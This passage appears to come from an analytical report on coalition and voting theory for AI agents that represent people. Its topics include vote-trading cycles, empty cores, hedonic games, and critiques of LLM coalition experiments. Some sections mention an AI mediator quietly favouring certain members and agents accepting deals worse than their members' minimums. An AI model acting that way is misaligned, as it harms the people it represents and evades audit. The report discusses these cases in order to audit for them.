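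### What a vote trade reveals about cycles

In *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, Bernholz (1973) argued that if a majority can gain by trading votes on two yes-or-no issues, a cycle must exist. Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, gave a shorter proof that covers any number of issues. Tullock had instead suggested, in *The Calculus of Consent*, that widespread vote trading would make cycles disappear.

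The proof assumes an odd number of voters, no ties in anyone's preferences, and views on each issue that don't depend on how the others turn out. A package is a set of decisions, one for each issue. The package P follows the majority on every issue, and it is what the assembly would choose without deals. Every other package goes against the majority on at least one issue, so it loses a majority vote to the package that switches that issue to the majority's side and leaves the rest alone. If a majority coalition can gain by trading votes, then P also loses to some package. Every package then loses to another, and because there is a finite number of them, a path that always moves to one that a majority prefers must eventually return to a package it has already visited.

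The proof applies to the building, with P standing for no repairs. In larger assemblies, however, a trade may benefit only the traders. Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, distinguishes a majority that imposes a new outcome from a few agents who change the outcome while everyone else's votes stay the same. Theorists long confused the two cases because two traders are always a majority in an assembly of three. Suppose instead that five households vote on a roof and a lift.

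| Household | Roof only | Lift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | -3 | 2 |
| 2 | -3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | -3 | -2 |
| 4 | -3 | 1 | -2 |
| 5 | -3 | -3 | -6 |

Without deals, both proposals fail 2 to 3. If households 1 and 2 trade votes, both pass 3 to 2, because household 3 still votes for the roof and household 4 for the lift. But the trade leaves a majority, households 3, 4 and 5, worse off. Households 3 and 4 can agree to vote against the proposals they mildly favour, which restores the original outcome. No majority prefers any other outcome to that one, so this assembly has a core despite the trade.

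An auditor should therefore count the members who gain from a trade, not the agents who voted for the result. If a majority gains, a cycle exists under the proof's assumptions, but if only a minority gains, the losers may be able to reverse the trade permanently. The assumption that issues are separate also matters. If a new boiler is worth buying only with new pipes, for example, agents may need a deal to reach a package that no majority would leave.

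### Decisions with more than one dimension

A decision about a single number usually doesn't lead to cycles. In the earlier repair fund example, the five members wanted to pay 10, 20, 20, 30 and 60. If each prefers amounts closer to their own, 20 is in the core. The three members who want 20 or less can vote down any higher amount, and the four who want 20 or more can vote down any lower one.

Adding another dimension usually removes this middle position. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that majority cycles then generally cover almost the whole range of policies. From almost any starting point, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any other point, including one that every voter likes less than the start. His assumptions are weak. Each voter's preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in policy do not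 cause jumps, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally.

For example, members D, E and F decide how much everyone pays each month into a repair fund and a garden fund. D wants to pay 20 into each. E wants 30 for repairs and 20 for the garden, and F wants 20 for repairs and 30 for the garden. Each member prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of the two amounts.

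| Vote | Proposal (repairs, garden) | Votes in favour | D's distance from ideal | E's distance | F's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (23, 23) | | 4.24 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 1 | (26.9, 26.9) | E and F | 9.76 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| 2 | (26.9, 13.2) | D and E | 9.69 | 7.47 | 18.16 |
| 3 | (13.2, 13.2) | D and F | 9.62 | 18.12 | 18.12 |
| 4 | (36.7, 36.7) | E and F | 23.62 | 17.99 | 17.99 |

After four votes, everyone pays 36.7 into each fund, which is more than any member wanted for either. All three members are much further from their ideals than at the start. An agenda setter who wanted large funds could have chosen these proposals in this order.

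Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that this works only if the agenda setter knows all the members' preferences. The voters must also support proposals that they barely prefer, as F does in the third vote for a gain of 0.04, and judge each proposal as it comes, without looking ahead. If the agenda setter has to announce every proposal in advance, well-informed voters can reason backwards from the last vote, and the agenda setter can no longer reach many of the distant outcomes. A rule that the last vote must compare the surviving proposal with the existing policy limits the agenda setter further. In the example, (36.7, 36.7) would lose that vote to (23, 23) by 3 to 0.

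Feld and colleagues also measure how hard it is to move away from the centre. A median line has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side of it. If all the median lines cross at one point, no majority prefers anything else to that point. Otherwise, the radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches all the median lines, measures how far the assembly is from having a core. To move away from the centre when the yolk is small, the agenda setter needs a long series of proposals that swing widely back and forth. For D, E and F the yolk has a radius of about 2.9, and the example starts almost exactly at its centre.

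Two of these obstacles may be smaller for AI agents. An agent can tell 18.16 from 18.12 and vote accordingly, and a drafter with access to the interviews would know every member's ideal. The rule about the last vote works as well against AI agents as against people.

### How many options a voting rule can handle

A designer can use a voting rule's Nakamura number to check whether the rule can cycle. This is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no agent common to all of them. The rule can cycle for some set of preferences if there are at least that many options. With fewer, there is always an option that no winning coalition wants to replace, whatever the members' preferences.

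To see why, suppose there are three winning coalitions and no agent belongs to all of them. Everyone in the first prefers option p to q, everyone in the second prefers q to r, and everyone in the third prefers r to p. Whichever option is chosen, one of the coalitions can replace it with an option its members prefer. Only an agent in all three coalitions would need circular preferences, so every agent's preferences can be consistent.

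In a group of n agents with one vote each, let q be the number of votes needed to pass a decision. If q is more than half of n but less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

| Agents | Votes needed | Nakamura number | Most options with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| any number | all | infinite | no limit |

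The number of options grows quickly when agents can trade across issues. Yes-or-no decisions on three repairs make eight packages, and an assembly of 100 would need a threshold of 88 votes to rule out cycles among them. Ten repairs make 1,024 packages, which would require unanimity. Thresholds this high make it easy for a few agents to block everything. The test is also designed for the worst case, so a threshold that passes it rules out cycles, but one that fails won't necessarily lead to them. If members have similar preferences, cycles may never occur, even under simple majority rule.

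### Cheap bargaining and the empty core

The optimistic view of AI representatives starts from the Coase theorem, from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a decision should agree on the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. Bargaining usually costs too much for this to happen, but Krier argues that agents could cut the cost of a negotiation from $10,000 in legal fees to pennies. *The Coasean Singularity?* makes a similar argument about markets, and adds that an agent can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for longer because it is limited by computing power rather than time.

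Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen objected in 1981 that the Coase theorem can fail with three parties even when bargaining is free. Coase restated their example in his reply that year, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. Two factories pollute the air around a laundry, and neither has to pay for the harm. Total profit would be highest if the laundry paid both factories to stay closed.

| Who makes an agreement | Their joint profit | Profit of all three firms |
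|---|---|---|
| nobody | | $35,000 (factory 1: $3,000; factory 2: $8,000; laundry: $24,000) |
| factories 1 and 2 | $15,000 | $39,000 |
| factory 1 and the laundry | $31,000 | $39,000 |
| factory 2 and the laundry | $36,000 | $39,000 |
| all three | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The amounts that the three pairs could make add up to $82,000, and each firm is in two pairs, so it would take $41,000 to keep every pair from leaving. The full agreement yields only $40,000. Suppose the firms divide it as $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. Factory 2 and the laundry get $35,250 between them, but they can make $36,000 on their own, so they leave and take $10,000 and $26,000. Factory 1 is back to $3,000. The two factories now have $13,000 between them but could make $15,000 together, so factory 2 leaves the laundry to join factory 1. The laundry then has a reason to approach factory 1, and so on.

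Contrary to the theorem, the starting rights matter here. If the factories needed the laundry's permission to operate, the core would contain only one outcome, in which the factories stay closed and the laundry keeps the full $40,000. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) shows that the original problem also depends on the exact figures. If the two factories could make only $12,000 together, satisfying every pair would take $39,500, which is less than the $40,000 available, so the full agreement would be stable. Robson calculates that three-party bargaining has a core five times out of six if all possible payoffs are equally likely.

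That estimate gives little reassurance about assemblies that vote. In Robson's calculation, a pair can secure anywhere from none to all of the gains from full agreement, and the core is empty only if the three pairs' fractions add up to more than 2. When three agents divide money by majority vote, every pair can take all of it, so the fractions add up to 3, the worst case in Robson's range.

Empty cores also disrupt bargaining in practice. In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) compared bargaining games with and without a core. They found significantly more inefficient agreements and more rounds of cycling when the core was empty, especially when it was unclear who held the rights. These results support the objection, although they don't come from AI agents.

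### What can stop a cycle

Agents may stop the cycle if they can see where it leads. Coase worked through six rounds of the firms' broken agreements, assuming that each new pair split its gain equally, and found that average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three firms do better under the full agreement, at $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so firms that understand this have a reason not to start the next round. The same reasoning applies to the three households. Over one cycle, the building's totals are -2, -1 and 0. If every household takes each role equally often, each loses an average of a third per step and would do better if nobody made deals.

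In *Coalition Formation as a Dynamic Process* (2003), Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray modeled this kind of foresight with coalitions that judge a move by the stream of payoffs they expect to follow it. In *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015), Ray and Rajiv Vohra studied which outcomes last when coalitions think ahead to the end of a chain of moves. In their version, a coalition that breaks away cannot dictate how the agents it leaves behind share what remains.

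Suppose the three repairs are services that the building votes on every year. A's agent can keep its deal with B's agent and earn 2 a year, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is now the discount factor for one year. Or it can accept C's offer and earn 5 once. If accepting the offer ends all deals in the building, A gets 0 from then on, and keeping the deal with B is better when δ is above 0.6. If B and C instead respond by trading with each other every year, A loses 6 a year from then on, and keeping the deal is better when δ is above about 0.27.

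Foresight can therefore make a coalition last, but here it preserves the deal that leaves C worse off by 6 every year. Whether the deal lasts also depends on what each agent expects the others to do. A's agent will break the deal if it thinks B's agent will forgive it.

#### Contracts and the cost of new deals

Coase's other reply was that Aivazian and Callen's firms make strange contracts, since anyone can leave them at will. He proposed penalties under which each factory would pay the laundry $10,000 if it reopened, and the laundry would pay the excluded factory $20,000 if it made a separate deal with the other. These sums are far larger than necessary. No pair can gain more than $750 by leaving the agreement, so a penalty slightly above that, paid to the excluded firm, would be enough to make the pair stay.

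In the building, a penalty of just over 3 would hold A's agent to its trade with B's, as long as C cannot pay A to leave. If C can pay, the penalty must exceed 8, because A and C together gain that much by passing repairs a and c instead of a and b. But the penalty then protects a deal that benefits two households and harms the third, whereas Coase's contract includes all three firms and raises their total profit. Binding promises favour whichever coalition signs first, which may not be the best one for the group.

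A contract also needs to be enforced. Krier expects automated escrow and reputation systems to do most of the enforcement, with courts as a fallback. He also acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a government cannot credibly promise not to use its power later, because nobody above it can enforce the promise. An assembly has the same problem if a majority can change its rules on penalties, because a majority that wants to escape the penalties can remove them.

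Even without contracts, the cost of making a new deal may keep agents in an old one. Aivazian and Callen later argued that such costs cannot make a stable agreement possible when the core is empty, assuming that they rise steeply with the number of partners. Robson showed that they can if separate deals cost nearly as much as the agreement that includes everyone. Suppose any two-party deal costs about $2,667 and the three-party deal costs $3,000. After these costs, the values of the three possible pairs add up to $74,000. Each agent belongs to two of those pairs, so the full agreement must yield half that total, $37,000, to keep any pair from leaving, and it yields exactly that amount. An assembly could create a similar effect by charging agents for private deals but not for proposals open to all members.

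#### Agendas and votes that change hands for good

An agenda setter can end a cycle by deciding when voting stops. If the drafter in the building offers repairs a and b as a package in a final vote against no repairs, the package passes 2 to 1. The drafter could just as well have offered a and c, or b and c, so it also chooses which household loses 6.

Krier describes an arrangement that leaves agents less to fight over. When a developer wants to buy a neighbourhood's consent, each homeowner privately enters a minimum price, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same price. Since a coalition of homeowners can't raise its own payments at the others' expense, the group has only one number to settle, much like the members who chose a single payment into the repair fund.

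Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey's *Trading Votes for Votes* (2019) studies trades in which votes change hands permanently, so the new holder of a vote can cast it or trade it again. Casella and Palfrey prove that when members' views on each issue don't depend on the other issues, some finite series of trades always leads to a stable allocation of votes, where no further trade would benefit everyone involved in it.

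This differs from the endless cycle among the households because the agents here cannot take back the votes they trade. Suppose A's agent gives B's agent its vote on repair b in exchange for B's vote on repair a. A's agent now controls two of the three votes on repair a, and B's agent controls two of the three on repair b. C's agent can still offer to support only repair a, and households A and C would both gain if only that repair passed. But A's agent no longer has a vote on repair b, and C's single vote cannot defeat it. The cycle therefore stops at its first step, with payoffs of (2, 2, -6).

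The proof about vote trading and cycles still holds, because a majority of households continues to prefer another package, but that majority no longer has the votes to pass it. In the original cycle, agents traded promises, so each agent kept its own vote and could use it differently when a better offer came along. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the software transfers the vote itself or only records a promise about how an agent will use it.

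### What software agents change

When the core is empty, faster bargaining lets agents repeat the cycle more often before a deadline but doesn't bring them closer to agreement. If the three households start from no repairs and follow their cycle, a deadline after 100 deals leaves them with repairs a and b, after 101 deals with only repair a, and after 102 with nothing. The outcome depends on where they are in the cycle when time runs out, so an agent that can delay its last message has an advantage. These conclusions come from the model, not from observing AI agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* also argues its points about speed and persistence from theory, and says the overall effect on welfare remains an empirical question.

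Speed could also help, since an agent that can work through the whole cycle in advance has a reason to avoid it. But this would work only if the other agents reasoned the same way or at least behaved predictably, and one agent's ability to calculate better does not guarantee either.

Krier conjectures that agents would settle on stable arrangements for most issues because constant renegotiation is expensive, even for very capable AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that agents will make negotiation cost pennies. Renegotiation stops only when it costs more than the agents can gain from it. Starting from no repairs, a fee of slightly more than 2 per agent for each new deal would keep A and B from trading. Once they have traded, it takes a fee of slightly more than 3 to stop A and C from undoing that trade. If the stakes are thousands of dollars and a new deal costs a few cents in computing,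 the cost will not prevent renegotiation. Krier also suggests that people could agree to fix some rules, such as basic property rights, and leave others open to negotiation. Choosing stability in this way seems safer than relying on the cost of computing.

Enforceable promises are the easiest change for designers to make, and the Stanford class legislature already enforced deals in code. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will make commitments much cheaper to enforce. In the building, A and B may never agree to their trade without enforceable promises. If their promises are enforceable, the trade goes through and C's agent can't break it up with a better offer. C is therefore better off when promises can't be enforced, unless its agent is one of the two that sign.

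## Predicting who joins which group, and when groups merge

In the building, a single vote bound all three households, but other decisions let several groups act separately. Members might, for example, form buying groups for electricity or split into teams that each review part of a budget. Their agents need to work out whom to join, but they don't need to assemble a majority.

Economists model how agents choose groups as a hedonic game, an idea that Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced in 1980. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to only by who else is in them. The outcome puts every agent in exactly one group, possibly alone. In *Hedonic games*, Aziz and Savani (2016) apply the model to people, robots and software agents.

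### Three tests of stability

Theorists use three main tests to judge whether a division will last.

- A division is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or be alone. The test assumes that a group has to accept anyone who wants to join.
- A division is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making someone in the group it joins worse off.
- A division is in the core, as before, if no set of agents would all gain by leaving together.

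The stability tests give different results for a two-agent game in an appendix to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). A strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak agent earns 0.25. If they team up, they earn about 0.63 and split it equally, about 0.32 each. Neither of the two possible divisions is Nash-stable, because the weak agent gains by joining the strong one when they are apart, and the strong agent gains by leaving when they are together. Staying apart is individually stable, however, because the strong agent would lose if the weak one joined. It is also in the core, because the two would not both gain by teaming up.

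This pair therefore keeps switching groups unless a group can turn an agent away. A designer can stop the switching by requiring a group's consent before anyone joins.

A Nash-stable division can also fail the core test. Suppose agents 1 and 2 form one pair and agents 3 and 4 form another. All four dislike being alone or in a group of three, but agents 1 and 3 prefer each other to their current partners. Neither gains by moving separately, because it would end up alone or in a group of three, but both gain if they leave together and form a new pair. Agents that can exchange private messages can arrange this, so an auditor of such an assembly should not rely on the Nash test alone.

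Some kinds of preferences guarantee a stable division. Suppose each agent scores every other agent, any two agents give each other the same score, and an agent values a group by adding up its scores for the others in it. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002) that a Nash-stable division then exists. If an agent gains 3 by moving, the agents it leaves and the agents it joins also gain 3 overall, so the total for everyone rises by 6. The number of divisions is finite, so the total cannot keep rising and the moves must stop. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel show that when agents instead value a group by the average score of its members, there may be no stable division under any of the three tests.

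### A hedonic game for language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu applied this theory to agents built on language models. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a group S is

v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in the group) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3

where |S| is the number of agents in the group. The first term assumes that one expert per skill is enough. The second is the cost of coordination, which is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two and 0.63 for three. The members share the value equally, so each gets v(S)/|S|.

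Language models sometimes pick the worse of two groups, so the formal model includes an error margin, ε. An agent reliably prefers one group to another only if its share in the first is larger by more than ε. The value gap, δ, is the smallest nonzero difference between an agent's shares in any two groups.

The paper's existence theorem guarantees a Nash-stable division if ε is less than δ/2 and two other conditions hold. First, replacing an agent with one at least as good at everything must never lower a group's value. Second, any move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the combined value of all the groups. As in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's proof, each such move raises the total, so letting agents move one at a time must eventually end in a stable division.

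Guo and colleagues report a δ of about 0.08, so the theorem needs ε to be below about 0.04. They measured 0.14 for Claude-3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. They acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't cover their own agents, and offer a second one that gives a minimum probability of stability:

Pr[Nash-stable] ≥ p^K × p_easy^(N − K) × γ

Here N is the number of comparisons the agents make, and K is the number of close ones, where the shares differ by less than 2ε. When asked again, an agent gives the same answer with probability p for a close comparison and p_easy for the rest. The last factor, γ, is the chance that agents with consistent answers reach a stable division. The formula treats the comparisons as independent. With 5 close comparisons out of 15, p = 0.86, p_easy = 0.98 and γ = 0.90, the minimum is about 35%.

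The experiment used six agents, two on each of the three models, and 200 questions. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their group or move, and one could move. An episode ended when no agent preferred to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each of six methods. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to list the skills in each group, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance, consider the burden of coordination and then state a preference.

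| How the agents chose groups | Nash-stable episodes | Consistency of answers | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 28.3% | | 0.58 |
| standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| greedy rule (join the group with the highest immediate share) | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| chain-of-thought (reason step by step) | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| majority of several chains of thought | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
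| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Groups of only Claude-3 agents were stable 81.2% of the time, more often than mixed groups, but their answers were less accurate, at 0.74.

### Why the 73.2% is hard to interpret

The paper illustrates its value function with three agents whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). It gives the values for agents 1 and 2 together and for all three. Calculating the remaining values shows that no agent has a reason to join a group.

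| Group | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Value | Share per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| all three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The formula gives each of the six agents in the experiment a value between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in a larger group. So the only Nash-stable division is the one in which all six agents stay alone.

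The reported results don't fit this. If 73.2% of episodes had ended with six agents alone, the average number of groups would have been at least 4.7. Guo and colleagues report an average of 2.8, so at most 36% of episodes can have ended in the division that is stable under their formula. The error margin, ε, can't explain the difference, because every agent loses at least 0.33 by joining any group, which is more than the largest ε they measured. Agents that fitted the paper's definition would therefore have left.

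The likely explanation is how the researchers tested for stability. They asked each agent three times per comparison whether it preferred another group, and counted the division as stable if no agent wanted to move. The 73.2% therefore measures how often all six agents said they were content. An agent that always answered "stay" would have passed this test in any group. In one episode that the paper describes as stable, a GPT-4 agent that had been on its own joined two others because its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, its share fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

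The value gap is also much smaller than reported. The second GPT-4 agent gets 0.182 in a pair with the first GPT-4 agent and 0.180 in a pair with the second Claude-3 agent. The unrounded difference is about 0.0017, so δ can't be 0.08, and the existence theorem would apply only if ε were below 0.001. The theorem isn't needed here, though, because staying alone is stable for these agents.

The 35% minimum relies on γ = 0.90, which Guo and colleagues estimated from the same episodes whose stability they were trying to predict. Their theorem also gives a formula for the lowest possible γ, 1 − exp(−δ/ε), where ε is the average over the models. With their own δ, the formula gives 0.38, which lowers the minimum to 14%. With δ = 0.0017, the minimum is below half a percent. Almost any result would exceed all of these minimums, as the observed 73.2% does.

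They also conclude that consistent answers matter more for stability than good ones, but their data can't separate the two effects. They compared only five methods, and consistency and quality had a correlation above 0.99 across them.

The experiment suggests that a structured list of questions makes a model's stated preferences more repeatable, and the list raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81 in these runs. Designers of interviews for AI representatives could try the same approach. But the models date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues call for tests on newer ones. The agents also represent skills rather than people, so the experiment could not test whether they would rank groups by what those groups do for a member, as a faithful representative would.

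No second experiment has confirmed the rates. In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo gives the same three figures of 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but attributes them to tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents and describes a different protocol, in which agents look a fixed number of steps ahead. The thesis also has its own minimum for the probability of stability, 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is now the chance that an agent errs within the steps it can look ahead, and η is the chance that those steps are too few. With the thesis's estimate of ε = 0.157 for GPT-4, this minimum is below zero for seven or more agents, so it guarantees nothing about groups of that size.

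### Groups that form around a text

Hedonic games leave out what a group stands for. When members have to agree on one document, such as a constitution, their agents may care much more about the wording than about who else supports it. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models this case by treating every possible text, including the existing document (the status quo), as a point in a space. Each agent has an ideal point and prefers texts closer to it.

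Briman and colleagues extend the model in *United for Change* (2020), in which Edith Elkind and colleagues studied how agents unite behind proposals to replace a status quo but did not specify where the proposals come from. In the extended model, they come from a mediator, an AI system that has no vote but decides which groups to approach and what to offer them.

Their paper includes an example with three agents, A, B and C, each starting in its own group with its ideal text. A's ideal is at distance 3 from B's and 5 from C's, and B's is at distance 2 from C's. One round goes like this:

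1. The mediator picks a group at random and pairs it with the nearest other group. A setting called α can make it favour groups near the centre or far from it, but here every group has the same chance. Suppose it picks C and pairs it with B.
2. The mediator proposes a compromise text, which is at distance 1 from both B's and C's ideals.
3. Each agent in the two groups compares the proposal with the status quo. The status quo is at distance 6 from B's ideal and 8 from C's, so both approve.
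4. The agents that approve move to a new group around the compromise, and any that refuse stay where they are. Under an optional rule called coalition discipline, nobody leaves a group unless enough of its members approve.
5. The process stops if the new group has a majority. B and C are two of the three agents, so it stops here. Otherwise the mediator would start another round.

A's agent never got to vote. If the mediator had picked A first, which happens one time in three, it would have paired A with B and left out C. If the compromise between A and B lies halfway between them, the distances in the example determine how far each text is from each agent's ideal.

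| Text | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| status quo | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| compromise between B and C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| compromise between A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B's ideal text | 3 | 0 | 2 |

All three agents prefer any of the last three texts to the status quo, so each text could have passed unanimously. The mediator's random draw determined which text won and which agent had no say. Briman and colleagues' process stops at the first majority, while the process in *United for Change* succeeds only if it finds a proposal with the most support possible, which here would include all three agents.

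### What the mediator can decide

Agents in this model compare a proposal with the status quo, not with the text their group already supports. When the status quo is bad, a mediator can therefore win majorities for very different proposals. Suppose the five members who wanted to pay 10, 20, 20, 30 and 60 into a repair fund currently pay nothing. Any payment below 20 is closer than 0 to everyone's ideal, and any payment below 40 is closer for four of the five. The mediator could assemble a large majority for either 5 or 39, and in both cases truthfully report that those members preferred the proposal to what they had.

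Briman and colleagues suggest that agents could instead compare a proposal with their group's current text. That would keep members from drifting away from a text they like, but the process would never start. An agent that begins alone with its ideal text is already at distance 0 from that ideal, so it would refuse every compromise. Agents would need another reason to join, such as a preference for larger groups.

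The mediator's formula also matters. If the compromise minimises the weighted sum of its distances from the two groups' texts, with larger groups getting more weight, the larger group gets its own text. Suppose two agents support a payment of 0 and one supports 30. Moving the proposal from 0 towards 30 brings it closer to one agent but further from two, so the weighted sum is smallest at 0. Briman and colleagues describe the compromise this way but wrongly say that in ordinary space it is the weighted average, which here would be 10. To get the average, the mediator has to minimise the weighted sum of the squared distances. An auditor should check which version the software uses, because the smaller group influences the text only if the distances are squared.

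Briman and colleagues first simulated the process with 10 to 1,000 agents choosing a point on a map, running each combination of settings 100 times. The number of rounds rose in proportion to the number of agents. Starting with groups far from the centre led to final proposals further from the winners' ideal points. Coalition discipline led to proposals closer to those points, but when agents also never approved anything worse than the status quo, some runs had no majority after 10,000 rounds.

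These distances count only the agents in the winning group, so a proposal that suits 51 agents scores well even if it is terrible for the other 49. An auditor who reruns the simulation should also measure the proposal's distance from the agents outside the group.

In the textual study, each agent's ideal was a sentence of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming, written by GPT-3.5. Software called the Universal Sentence Encoder turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two. To find a compromise, the mediator prompted GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined the two groups' texts, and chose the one closest to the weighted average of those two texts. The study compared three versions of this prompt with two simpler mediators.

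| Mediator | Average rounds to a majority |
|---|---|
| ten candidates, prompt 1 | 4.8 |
| ten candidates, prompt 2 | 5.1 |
| ten candidates, prompt 3 | 5.5 |
| one candidate | 7.5 |
| a random sentence | 41.8 |

Generating several candidates and measuring their distances was somewhat faster than asking for one sentence. But a mediator that proposed random sentences (last row) still assembled a majority in about 42 rounds, either because the sentences were better than the status quo or because some simulated agents occasionally approved worse texts. Reaching a majority is therefore weak evidence that a text is a good compromise.

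No person judged any of these sentences. The same language model wrote the ideals and the compromises, and the agents' preferences were distances between lists of numbers. Two sentences can share almost every word and still support opposite policies, so a designer should test the distance measure on pairs such as "we should ban coal" and "we should not ban coal" before using it. Briman and colleagues also assume that the mediator knows every agent's true ideal, and leave open what happens when agents misreport it. An agent that expects the mediator to average positions might exaggerate its own to bring the text closer to its true ideal.

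The mediator can favour some members without breaking any rule, by choosing a different candidate from the ten or by approaching the same two groups first every time. An auditor should ask the operator to keep a record of the rejected candidates and the order of the pairings. The auditor can then rerun the process with different random draws to see how often each member ends up outside the majority. If one member is nearly always outside while others with similarly unusual views are not, the auditor should examine the pairing rule.

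### Matching the model to the assembly

Which of these models fits depends on whether one group's decision binds people outside it. For buying groups or project teams that don't affect each other, an analyst can use a hedonic game. The analyst lists the possible groups and uses the interviews, not the agents' skills, to estimate what each group is worth to every member. If the software lets agents join any group freely, the Nash test applies. If groups can refuse new members, individual stability is the better guide. If agents can message each other privately, the core test is needed as well.

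There are 203 ways to divide six agents into groups, so a computer can check them all. For ten agents there are 115,975 ways, and for 15 there are more than a billion. Checking one proposed division for stability remains easy, because the Nash test only compares each agent's group with the others it could join. Finding a stable division is hard in general, so for a large assembly an analyst may have to simulate the agents' moves and see where they stop.

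Members also change their minds, and a new interview can make a division into groups unstable. The operator may then want a stable division that disrupts as few people as possible. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (2026) measures disruption by the smallest number of agents that have to change groups to restore stability.

A hedonic game is the wrong model when a group's actions affect agents outside it. In the building, household C is alone whether or not A and B trade votes, but it loses only if they do. A hedonic game allows only one value for being alone, so it can't represent that loss. An analyst can detect this mistake by keeping an agent's group the same, regrouping the others, and asking the agent to rank its options again. If the ranking changes, the groups affect one another and the analyst needs a different model.

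The compromise model fits better when a group is choosing one text that will bind everyone. The analyst needs each member's ideal, the status quo, the mediator's rule for choosing groups and the number of approvals required. The model predicts that an agent will approve any text that is closer to its member's ideal than the status quo is. Agents that keep refusing such texts may be holding out for a better offer, as agents can in Baron and Ferejohn's model. Agents that approve texts further from the ideal than the status quo may be returning a favour. The distance measure may also be wrong. The analyst can check it by asking members whether they prefer the proposed text or the status quo.

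## Testing how language-model agents bargain for the people they represent

The theory of coalitions assumes that agents know which proposals can pass, whose votes a proposal needs and when their own vote decides the outcome. A language model may get these things wrong even with its member's wishes on record, so a designer has to test it. In the experiments so far, agents readily passed deals at someone else's expense but often missed deals that everyone would have accepted.

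### What a useful test needs

To judge an agreement, the experimenter has to know what each outcome is worth to everyone represented. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips and randomly set what most colours were worth to each player, so they could calculate the largest possible gain for each group. In games with three colours, groups of people reached 59% of that gain on average, and groups of language-model agents reached up to 62%. The people proposed trades that looked fair but were refused more often, while the agents offered larger concessions and usually accepted each other's offers. The totals alone don't show this difference, so a test should also record the offers. However, the players in this study traded in pairs and never voted.

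Each party also needs a known fallback, since an agreement worth less than the fallback is worse than no agreement. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran five-party negotiations with several models. GPT-5.4-Mini, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had the highest agreement rate, at 99.5% of games. But in about two-thirds of its games, at least one party accepted less than its minimum.

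Votes have to be binding, because an agent loses nothing by saying it supports a deal. The test also needs many runs, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same agent may make a different offer the next time. An experiment that compares two conditions should use the same games in both, so that easier games can't explain a difference in results.

Finally, the experimenter should calculate how well an agent would do by choosing at random. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave agents a menu of four plans, two of which benefited everyone. An agent that picked at random would propose one of those two half the time, so a success rate of 31 in 60 is close to what chance would produce.

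### Majority rule and the group left out

Ali's first experiment compared majority rule with unanimity. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group, and one of them was the agenda setter. There were eight possible plans. In 12 of the 18 games, the groups' interests conflicted and exactly one plan left all three better off than the fallback.

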